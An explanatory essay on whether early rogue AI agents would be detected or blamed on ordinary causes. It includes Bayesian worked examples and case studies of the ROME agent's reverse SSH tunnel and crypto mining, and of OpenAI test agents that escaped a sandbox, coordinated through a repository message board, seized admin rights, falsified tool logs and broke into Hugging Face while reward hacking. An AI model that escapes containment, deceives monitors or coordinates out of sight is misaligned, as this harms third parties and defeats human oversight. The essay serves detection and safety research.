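# Would an early rogue AI be noticed, or mistaken for something ordinary?

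## What a rogue AI is, and two views of how the first ones would appear

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes consequential actions which its developer and operator did not authorise and would have stopped. The developer is the company that trained the system, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the operator is whoever put it to work. Researchers disagree about whether people would recognise the first rogue AIs. Some expect that people would see the effects but blame something familiar, such as a misconfigured server, a criminal or a foreign government. Others expect that someone would soon expose the first rogue systems, because they would be clumsy and would depend on equipment that other people watch. The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations or tried to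 deceive people in them. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* put the time to detection at several days at least, and weeks or months in some cases.

Most of the worry is about agents. Unlike a chatbot that only answers prompts with text, an agent is a model that pursues a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line. It works in a loop, taking a step and using the result to choose the next. People set the goals and provide the means, as the security executive Loris Degioanni says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, and the agent decides how to reach those goals. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

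A trained model consists of its weights, which are very large files of numbers. Anyone who has the files can run a copy, but running it takes compute, meaning processors and time on them. An AI would need both weights and compute to keep operating beyond its developer's reach, and these needs affect whether anyone would catch it.

The definition doesn't require malice or consciousness. In an example from The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, a company tells an AI to cut the cost of its computing infrastructure, and the AI shuts down systems that the company needs. An agent that robs a bank because a thief directed it to is not rogue, because its operator wanted the robbery. David Krueger, writing in Fortune (2026), described a case that only just fits the definition but would have been obvious to anyone. A safety director at Meta told her own agent to stop deleting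 her emails in bulk, and it kept deleting them.

Other definitions are much narrower. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His definition concerns what a system could do, so a system might meet it for years without doing anything odd for anyone to investigate. Bengio's account of how a goal-directed system comes to do things nobody asked for is more useful here. He explains that the system sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of the goal a human gave it. For example, an agent told to pass a test may adopt the subgoal of obtaining the answers.

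### What "being caught" involves

To say that someone "caught" a rogue AI runs together four events, which can happen months apart and in different organisations:

1. Someone notices an anomaly, such as a strange login or an oversized bill.
2. Someone traces the anomaly to an AI system.
3. Someone recognises that the AI acted without authorisation.
4. Someone who can respond, by cutting off access or warning others, hears about it.

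Noticing an intrusion achieves little by itself. *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the alarms went off but ranked the intrusion too low to matter. Even investigators who trace an intrusion to an AI agent may reasonably look for the person who sent it, since criminals and intelligence services can use agents too.

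Even after someone correctly identifies what an AI has done, others may not be told. Krueger's cases in Fortune include a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and no law required anyone to disclose it. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-statistics service on 18 June 2026, the government complained that OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell it, Live Science reports. Such a delay can happen because a company is slow to discover an incident or slow to report it, and the two problems need different remedies.

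Identification, as distinct from noticing, means tracing an event to an AI system and recognising that the system acted without authorisation. The identification lag is the time from the first unauthorised act to that point. Counting from the first detection instead can make the lag look shorter. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, shut down an evaluation within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Transformer counts the same case among those that took days to detect, because the agents had been misbehaving before anyone noticed the transfers.

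### The worry about misattribution

Misattribution means assigning an event to the wrong cause or the wrong actor. The argument that it would happen to early rogue AIs has three premises:

1. Odd events are common. Large computer networks produce failed logins, crashed jobs and unexplained traffic every day.
2. Each odd event has an ordinary cause that is likelier than a rogue AI.
3. Investigators stop when an ordinary cause fits.

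It follows that people would notice many of a rogue AI's early acts but attribute them to something else. The default explanation is the cause that investigators consider first, and the worry is that default explanations are broad enough to cover a good deal of rogue behaviour.

An AI agent that makes no attempt to hide can still leave a mess that even a competent investigator could mistake for a botched software update. As long as rogue AIs are rare, an engineer who blames the update will nearly always be right, so the habit is hard to fault or unlearn. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that people would also miss an AI's plotting because they assumed it was too stupid to plot. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also expected attribution to be difficult, and thought that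 even short-lived autonomy in AI systems might be enough to cause this difficulty.

Of the three premises, the one about investigators stopping early is the most open to objection. People close a ticket about a slow server in minutes but take longer over a case involving deaths, so the argument is much stronger for small events than for large ones.

For large events there is some evidence from role-play. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, ran the same scenario with four groups that included current and former US officials. The groups played a committee advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody told them who was responsible. All four groups argued about it, because the answers called for incompatible responses. If China had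 done it, participants saw an act of war, and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could not do both. (They did find some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure.)

The exercises are good evidence that a wrong attribution would have serious consequences, but we can't infer much from them about how often officials would make one. The participants knew the exercise was about advanced AI, and the organisers had picked many of them for their work on AI policy, so they considered a rogue AI as a possible cause from the start. They were then given the correct attribution one game week later. Real investigators would not have been prompted to think about AI, and nobody would give them the answer.

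### The sceptical reply

Sceptics can accept that odd events are common and that most have ordinary causes, but they deny that a rogue AI would be mistaken for one of those causes for long.

One reason is that a system only just able to act on its own would make mistakes, repeat steps that had already failed and do things no human intruder would bother to do. The ordinary explanation would fit at first, but less well with each new piece of evidence.

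Sceptics also point out that the laboratory that built the model can watch for signs the victim might miss. It can log what its agents do and what its processors are running, and it has a strong commercial reason to guard the weights. It should be able to detect theft of the weights or strange usage inside the company, even if an outsider would not recognise the signs. However, the participants whose views the Federation of American Scientists collected worried that security at the leading AI companies lags behind the growing strategic value of the weights.

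A large model also needs specialised processors, many of which are in data centres whose owners meter and bill for usage. An AI running without permission is using somebody's processors, and the owner can check what they are being used for.

For these reasons, a rogue AI would have to go unrecognised by the victim, the laboratory and the owner of the processors, and an explanation that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others. A tired administrator may attribute strange traffic to a criminal gang, but a laboratory that finds the same traffic in its own agent's logs cannot explain it that way.

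But the checks on weights and compute work mainly against an AI that leaves its developer's machines. An agent that misbehaves on those machines, during a job the developer started, doesn't steal weights or add to anyone else's compute bill. OpenAI's agents were in that position when they attacked Hugging Face. The sceptic can then rely only on the agent being clumsy and the laboratory being willing to read its own logs.

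### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

The disagreement grew out of an older one about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most fields. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers test an AI in a sandbox and find that it behaves better the smarter they make it. They take this as proof that the AI is safe and let it out. Bostrom called what happens next the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. Its good behavior in the sandbox proves little, because an AI with bad goals would also have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off.

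Bostrom added two variants that bear on detection more directly than the famous version. In one, an AI that is not trying to survive malfunctions in some reassuring way, and its makers shut it down. The engineers who examine the failure know that an AI caused it, but they draw a false lesson that leads them to trust their next system more. In the other, an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy gives helpful answers, without pretence, because it has no better method. It later becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Before then, it has no hidden plan for an inspector to find.

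The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the pretence implausible. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that a learning system with limited resources would find it easier to have human values than to fake them. A faker would have to model a tangled network of human beliefs and judgements and keep its own conduct consistent with all of it, and "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". Goertzel limited the claim to systems whose teachers have taught them their values consistently, and which have little computing power beyond what their teachers' requests demand. He also allowed that it might hold for some designs and not others. The condition about spare computing power looks the least likely to hold now that developers let agents reason at length before they act.

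Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, named Goertzel's view the "sordid stumble". On this view, an AI without desirable values will reveal that it lacks them before it is able to deceive people about it. They located the dispute at the point in Bostrom's story where an AI of intermediate intelligence discovers that its values differ from those its makers want and that it can get away with hiding the difference. Goertzel expected the AI to behave badly before it had learned either that people objected or how to fake something better. The turn and the stumble both describe the AI, but Baum and colleagues cautioned that detection also depends on how hard people look, so a poor deceiver can succeed if people are inattentive and a skilled one can fail if they are determined.

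Bostrom and Goertzel were arguing about how an AI's values would be judged by its developers, who already know that they are looking at an AI. A hospital or bank affected by an agent's mistakes does not know this, so there the sordid stumble ensures only the first of the four events, noticing. Both views can therefore be right about the same system at the same time, since its developer, if it is paying attention, sees a misbehaving agent while the bank mistakes the agent for a hacker.

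The views can also be right about different levels of capability. Baum and colleagues did not choose between them. They treated the dispute as uncertainty about one number, the probability *P* that people fail to contain a dangerous AI, and took a weighted average:

*P* = *W* × *P*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *W*) × *P*<sub>G</sub>

Here *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability if Bostrom is right, *P*<sub>G</sub> is the lower probability if Goertzel is right, and *W* is the weight given to Bostrom's view. With the invented values *P*<sub>B</sub> = 0.9, *P*<sub>G</sub> = 0.3 and *W* = 0.5, the result is 0.6. A fixed *W* makes sense if one of the two must be wrong about every system. If weak systems stumble and reveal their bad values, while strong ones can hide theirs until they turn on people, *W* should rise with capability, and evidence about its value today is a weaker guide to its value later.

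Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to expect one. He proposed experiments on systems below human level to find out under what conditions agents take such turns. The difficulty is that Bostrom's story also includes early failures. Before his AI leaves the sandbox, a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators correctly blame errors of judgement by the AIs in control, engineers build smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Bostrom and Goertzel would therefore both expect to see a run of clumsy failures first, each caught and explained.

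## How an ordinary explanation absorbs a strange event

An engineer who blames an odd event on a failed update rather than a rogue AI is judging which cause is more likely. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out when that judgement is sound and what should change it.

### The odds calculation

Write *R* for the hypothesis that a rogue AI caused the event, *O* for the hypothesis that something ordinary did, and *E* for a new piece of evidence. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

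*P*(*R* | *E*) / *P*(*O* | *E*) = (*P*(*R*) / *P*(*O*)) × (*P*(*E* | *R*) / *P*(*E* | *O*))

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of a rogue AI against an ordinary cause once the evidence is in. They equal the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under a rogue AI than under an ordinary cause. (The formula comes from writing out Bayes' theorem for each hypothesis and dividing one by the other. The overall probability of the evidence, which would be very hard to estimate, cancels.)

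The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's servers produce 10,000 strange events with ordinary causes for every one caused by a rogue AI, so the prior odds of a rogue AI are 1 to 10,000. One night, severe alerts go off. They are equally likely under both explanations, so the odds don't change. An engineer then checks the records and finds that the alerts came when an AI agent was using its tools. That match is 1,000 times more likely if the agent is responsible, which brings the odds to 1 to 10. Next, the engineer finds a log of the agent issuing the command that set off the alerts. This is also 1,000 times more likely if the agent is responsible, so the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of a rogue AI.

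| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of rogue AI to ordinary cause | Probability of rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Loud alert | 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Timing matches the agent's tool use | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Log of the agent issuing the command | 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The alert didn't change the relative odds of the explanations, and a louder one wouldn't have either. A loud alert helps get somebody to look, but identifying the cause takes evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, which can be as undramatic as two columns of timestamps that line up.

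An alert can even lower the odds that a rogue AI is responsible. Criminals who break into cloud computers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, running the processors hard on calculations that earn digital money. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attackers doing this through companies' connections to Amazon's AI service, a new version of an old attack. If criminals are ten times as likely as rogue AIs to mine cryptocurrency, an alert about mining has a likelihood ratio of one tenth, and the odds in the example fall to 1 to 100,000.

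The prior odds can change too. After the incidents of summer 2026, an AI company might reasonably start with odds of 1 to 100 when it sees strange traffic from its own training servers. The timing match alone would then raise the odds to 10 to 1.

The calculation leaves out the fact that someone has to look for the evidence. Nobody compares alert times with an agent's records unless they already think the agent is worth checking, and at odds of 1 to 10,000 it hardly is. The odds can stay there permanently while records that would settle the case go unread. Detection therefore often depends on something persuading a person to run the next check. They don't have to believe an AI was responsible to do that, since a 9% chance is ample reason to spend an afternoon reading logs.

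### The ROME alerts

ROME is an AI agent for programming and other computer work, built by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) is a technical report that mostly explains how the team trained ROME. It describes the incident in a few paragraphs of a chapter on training data.

The team was having agents attempt large numbers of tasks in sandboxes and recording the attempts to use as training material. Its first warning of a problem came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from its training statistics. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, and the team met urgently. The alerts were severe, and they included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

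Wang and colleagues write that the team at first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. Both were sensible guesses. Years earlier, Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* had described several groups of attackers who singled out Alibaba's cloud servers for illicit mining, so outside attackers were a familiar explanation for mining traffic there.

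The violations then recurred intermittently across multiple runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and the traces of the agent's training, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team saw the agent initiating the steps that led to the traffic. These steps were neither requested in the task prompts nor needed for the tasks. In what Wang and colleagues call the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a type of remote-access connection, from an Alibaba machine to an outside address. They also report that it diverted graphics processors from training to mining.

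The alerts brought the team together, but it considered only the usual explanations until somebody compared the records and the team began to suspect the agent. Recurrence alone does little to distinguish a rogue agent from a persistent intruder, who would also come back, but here it kept the case open long enough for somebody to compare the records.

The team had unusually good records because each attempt at a task was future training material. For that purpose, rather than for security, the system stored the agent's planning, tool calls and file edits, along with the responses it got. The cloud firewall and the training team were also both connected to Alibaba, which should have made it easier to compare their records. In the terms of the sceptical argument, the victim, the laboratory and the owner of the processors were close to being one organisation. If somebody else's agent had probed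 a hospital's network, the hospital would have had little more than the firewall alerts.

Wang and colleagues don't say when the first alert came or when they identified the agent, so outsiders can't work out how long identification took. Afterwards they reviewed the logs of the entire dataset, sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories, and built new training tasks containing security traps, each paired with a recording of safe conduct. The team also tightened restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

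The wider world was slower to notice. The team posted its report on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, but the incident reached a wide audience only in early March 2026, when it was covered by outlets such as The Block, in *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). For about two months, the account of an agent breaching its sandbox was public, but in a paper that people read, if at all, for its training methods.

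### Doubts about the account

Everything known about the incident comes from the team that built the agent. The team published no raw logs with its account, and neither it nor Alibaba immediately replied when Axios asked for comment. The press coverage doesn't corroborate the account, because it relies on the same few paragraphs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the incident in its monitor, but the entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, is an AI-generated summary of press reports. The entry's stated reasons for counting the event as an incident concern a wrongful-death lawsuit, AI-powered toys and some deleted emails, and don't mention ROME.

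Some retellings added details. SC Media's *The ROME Incident*, a column by the security executive Shira Shamban, dates the alerts to 3–7 March 2026 and says the agent authorised payments from corporate digital wallets. The team's own account doesn't mention wallets, and the team had published it by January, so the alerts can't have happened in March. A reader of the column would reasonably think somebody had investigated the incident further, but the added details have no visible source.

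*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) points out that the operator, the victim and independent reviewers all agree on the basic sequence of events in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although the complete transcripts aren't public in that case either. The ROME story has only one source, which makes it less well supported, but that is no reason to think the ROME team made it up. The story shows that the team's own sandbox leaked, and the team put it deep inside a long report about something else, which would be an odd way to seek publicity.

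It is also unclear which model misbehaved. Wang and colleagues describe the incident in their account of collecting training data, a stage at which they ran several agent frameworks with different language models. But in the same passage they attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for success. It may therefore have been ROME in training or another model producing examples for ROME to learn from. Either would be an agent acting without authorisation, so the uncertainty hardly affects the question of detection, but it does make it harder to tell which training method produced the behaviour.

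The most damaging doubt is whether the agent produced the traffic at all. In *sfv's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, a commenter asked why the team had ruled out a malicious software package. Programmers and agents routinely install packages written by strangers, and an attacker can plant harmful code in one. The commenter's main evidence was the connection to an outside address. An outsider would want such a connection to get in and look around, but an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud would have almost no use for it.

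The suggestion fits the setting. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, so its agents were handling a great deal of other people's software. Attackers do use AI tools as a way in: Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reported a warning from China's cybersecurity agency that malicious add-ons for AI systems could trick users into running mining software. (The warning came after the ROME incident and was about users, so it shows only that the method is a real one.)

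A planted package would also make the timing match in the worked example much weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 of the ordinary causes is planted software that an agent runs without knowing what it contains. Such software would produce suspicious traffic exactly when the agent runs code. The timing would then match in at least 1 in 100 of the ordinary cases, so the match's likelihood ratio could not exceed 100, and the odds after it would be at most 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10. Planted software would account for nearly all of the remaining ordinary probability. A log showing only that the agent ran the code would not change the odds further, because the same log would be just as likely if the software were planted.

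"Something ordinary" covers many possible causes, so when the evidence rules out one, another that fits the evidence can replace it. To identify a rogue AI, an investigator has to find evidence against the ordinary cause that most closely resembles one, not just against a typical ordinary cause.

In the ROME case, the wording of the agent's commands would probably show whether the agent or a planted package was responsible. If the agent itself wrote the instructions that opened the connection and started the mining, a planted package is unlikely. If the agent only installed something and the traffic followed, the package is the better explanation. Wang and colleagues write that the agent proactively initiated the tool calls and code that led to the traffic, which suggests the agent was responsible but could describe either case. Their later safety work simulated attacks through malicious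 files and vulnerable packages, so they knew of the possibility. It would have been careless not to check for it, but they don't report having done so.

If the commenter is right, the team's first guess of an outside compromise was correct, and it later mistakenly blamed its agent for a hacker's work. People who have recently read about rogue AIs could make that mistake more often, because they start out thinking a rogue AI is more likely.

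Writers have also disagreed about the agent's motive. Shamban writes in a column that the agent decided it needed more computing power and capital. Live Science describes the mining as a side effect of training and says its trigger is unclear. The team's phrase, "instrumental side effects", is vague enough to fit either account. But investigators can identify a rogue AI without determining its motive.

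Code that an agent ran very probably set off the alerts, based on the public evidence. It is still unclear whether the agent or an outsider was behind that code. The team, which has seen the logs, believes it was the agent.

### When a default explanation gives way

Other odd events also have default explanations, such as spam for a strange message or a human attacker for an intrusion, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Investigators abandon a default explanation when they find evidence that it predicts badly, and they are most likely to find such evidence after a fix has failed.

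A fix is a test of the explanation behind it. Suppose that an engineer blames a misconfigured firewall, corrects the setting, and would expect the correction to stop the trouble nineteen times in twenty if the diagnosis were right. If the trouble returns anyway, and a rogue agent would certainly have carried on, the failed fix has a likelihood ratio of 20 against that diagnosis. Twenty is far too little to overcome prior odds of 1 to 10,000, and an intruder with another way in would survive the fix too. But the engineer now knows that the convenient answer was probably wrong and has a reason to look at more records. (The ROME team mentions no attempted fix. In its case the recurrence alone was enough.)

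After that, investigators rely mostly on matching records, and a match is better evidence when the agent can't alter both records. During the OpenAI incident, some agents tried to falsify the records of their own tool use, and *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* reports that about 7% of these attempts succeeded. An investigator with only the agent's own log would have to allow for the possibility that it was false. The ROME team also had a firewall log from a separate system.

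When a problem is intermittent, a fix can easily seem to work when it hasn't. If violations occur at random, once every ten days on average, a week without any will follow a useless fix about half the time. The engineer sees a quiet week, stops investigating and no longer collects the evidence that would have shown the problem remained. The end of a training run could mislead people in the same way. The alerts would stop because the agent had stopped, but whoever last changed a setting could get the credit.

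The default explanation is even harder to overturn when logs are missing. Without a record of what the agent did, an investigator can't compare how well each explanation fits the evidence, so the odds stay near the prior whatever the truth is. The investigator may then report that there is no evidence of AI involvement. That would be accurate, but it shouldn't reassure anyone, because it would be equally accurate if an agent had done everything.

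Even good evidence has no effect if nobody is responsible for pursuing it. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that agents under training at OpenAI reached the internet from 26 May 2026, and that an internal team observed problematic behaviour in late May. The team escalated this but got no adequate response. The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face began on 10 July, about six weeks after they first reached the internet.

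## Alerts inside the laboratory

A laboratory already knows that agents are running on its machines, so its staff only need to notice when one goes beyond its assigned task. The sceptics are therefore most likely to be right about laboratories, and OpenAI has published enough about the summer of 2026 to check whether they are.

### What a laboratory can watch

Ordinary security tools log network traffic and the use of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Job records show which training run or test an agent belongs to, and other tools raise an alarm when a shared server fails. The alerts mostly go to on-call security engineers, who usually deal with human intruders and broken software.

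A laboratory can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs. There is too much of it for people to read, so another model reads it first and passes suspicious cases to a person. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes OpenAI's system as of March 2026, which reviewed the work of its internal coding agents after each session ended. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said the system had found cases that people would probably have missed, but that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many the system missed in real traffic.

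Sometimes a laboratory does notice and act, as the sceptic predicts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff limited access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests run before staff got access had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitor that covers the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access. It published the account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

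### From the first notes to the shutdown

That break-in is a harder case for the sceptic. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, whose main findings the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate.

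The trouble began in training, with tasks that the agents could not do. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but could not open them because it had no internet access. It kept trying to get out, including through Artifactory, an internal repository from which agents fetched software packages. That attempt failed but left a file behind. (OpenAI later found that agents had written a file there as early as 20 April.) On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note in the repository asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and they came to use the repository as a message board.

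OpenAI mentions no alert from those weeks. The agents used a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, so a log of credential use would have shown permitted users on a permitted service. Only someone reading the notes, or the agents' reasoning about them, would have seen anything odd.

By 26 May, agents had found a way through the repository to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw several instances of unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. The team therefore knew that an AI was responsible and that it was breaking the rules, but *Deviant Machines* reported that the team's warning got no adequate response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that people did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment.

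The next signal was an alert on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep inside the research network. In a port sweep, something tries many connections to see which ones answer, as intruders do when looking for a way in. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued. The evening before, agents had gained administrator rights over the repository, which responders would not discover for another eight days.

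OpenAI discovered the breach because heavy use by the agents took the repository down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised user account, added code and changed settings. They concluded that someone had taken administrator control. OpenAI took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

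As a software repair, this was quick and thorough. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

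The fix had failed, but OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between the restart and 19 July, a period that includes the whole intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 universal time on 19 July, five o'clock on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, when the security tool flagged unusual use of the repository's credentials. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, but this time they began stopping the runs, at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents had taken control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. One agent had also solved its assigned problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

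On 20 July OpenAI linked its findings to the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version that had been running with little traffic. Even during a company-wide emergency, the laboratory took several days to find all the copies it was running itself.

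OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and 55 days after they first reached the internet through the repository. Neither figure describes the failure very well, because OpenAI never mistook its agents for hackers. Each time responders investigated an alert, they traced it to the agents or to something the agents had done. The people who recognised the behaviour as unauthorised in May could not get an adequate response, and those who could have stopped the run in June looked at the behaviour and let it continue.

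### "It is only a test"

OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the run continue. The most likely reason is that they expected to see hacking during a hacking test. An agent doing the exercise is about as likely to sweep ports as one that has gone outside it, so the staff could not have told from the alert alone which was happening.

The message board was better evidence. ExploitGym is meant to measure whether a model can find and exploit a weakness by itself, and it no longer measures that when an agent reads other agents' notes. The staff could have stopped the run just because its results were worthless, without having any opinion about rogue AI.

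This default explanation is hard to give up because much of it is true. The agents were in a test, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and most of what the agents did was an attempt to pass. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were mostly looking for a way around problems that they could not solve and that may have had no solution.

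The same facts are behind a public dispute over whether the models "went rogue". On one view, the hacking happened because OpenAI trained the models to be persistent, told them to hack and removed the safeguards. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models trying to solve the test. It classes them as reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task in a way that its designers did not intend. This explanation doesn't require the models to have wanted to escape.

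OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own machines but not on somebody else's, so the break-in at Hugging Face can't have been part of the exercise. Some agents recognised this in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", and OpenAI found others that read the message board and refused to take part.

By the definition used here, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue, whatever they were trying to achieve, because nobody had authorised the intrusion and OpenAI would have stopped it. The events of late June are less clear. OpenAI's staff knew about some of what the agents were doing and chose not to stop it, which makes it hard to say that OpenAI would have stopped them. The staff would probably have decided differently had they known about the administrator rights, since responders who found evidence of those rights on 5 July took the repository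 offline the same day.

A test may overstate how badly a model would behave with customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which the company found somewhat surprising. But this difference doesn't help an engineer decide whether to stop a run, because Hugging Face's servers were real whatever the agents believed about the test.

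### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

In its defence, OpenAI says that the products it sells already had stronger safeguards and that the test lacked them. Before July, it monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it acknowledges that those monitors did not run on the evaluations in the incident.

Some of the evidence for this defence is weaker than the rest. OpenAI says that the classifiers protecting its public products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym is a hacking exercise, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that kept strictly to it. Staff would therefore have learned nothing new from such a flag on 27 June.

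The evidence about "auto-review" is stronger. In this mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. The company also found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the models have the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. That is a good reason to use such instructions and software, but the finding concerns preventing bad behaviour rather than noticing it.

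OpenAI has also replayed the incident with its newer monitors. In August it said they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. By October it had more precise figures. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before the agents could reach outside services.

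The monitors would probably have raised an alert, but the replay was a fairly easy test. OpenAI ran it, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle something unfamiliar. The replay also tested only the monitors, not how people respond to an alert. On 27 June, a working alert reached people who correctly traced it to the agents within the same investigation, and the run continued.

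OpenAI also had chances to notice the problem before July. When it reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the research model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. The evidence was in the chain of thought, where the agents were often very explicit about what they were doing.

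The company concedes part of this. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have". "Should have" is easier to defend, because one of the signals was an internal team watching agents use the internet without permission.

### What has changed since July

In its most direct response to the June decision, OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, an engineer needed a reason to stop a run. Responders could still dismiss an alert as false by saying the activity is only a test, so OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and deciding in advance who may stop a run and who may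 approve a restart.

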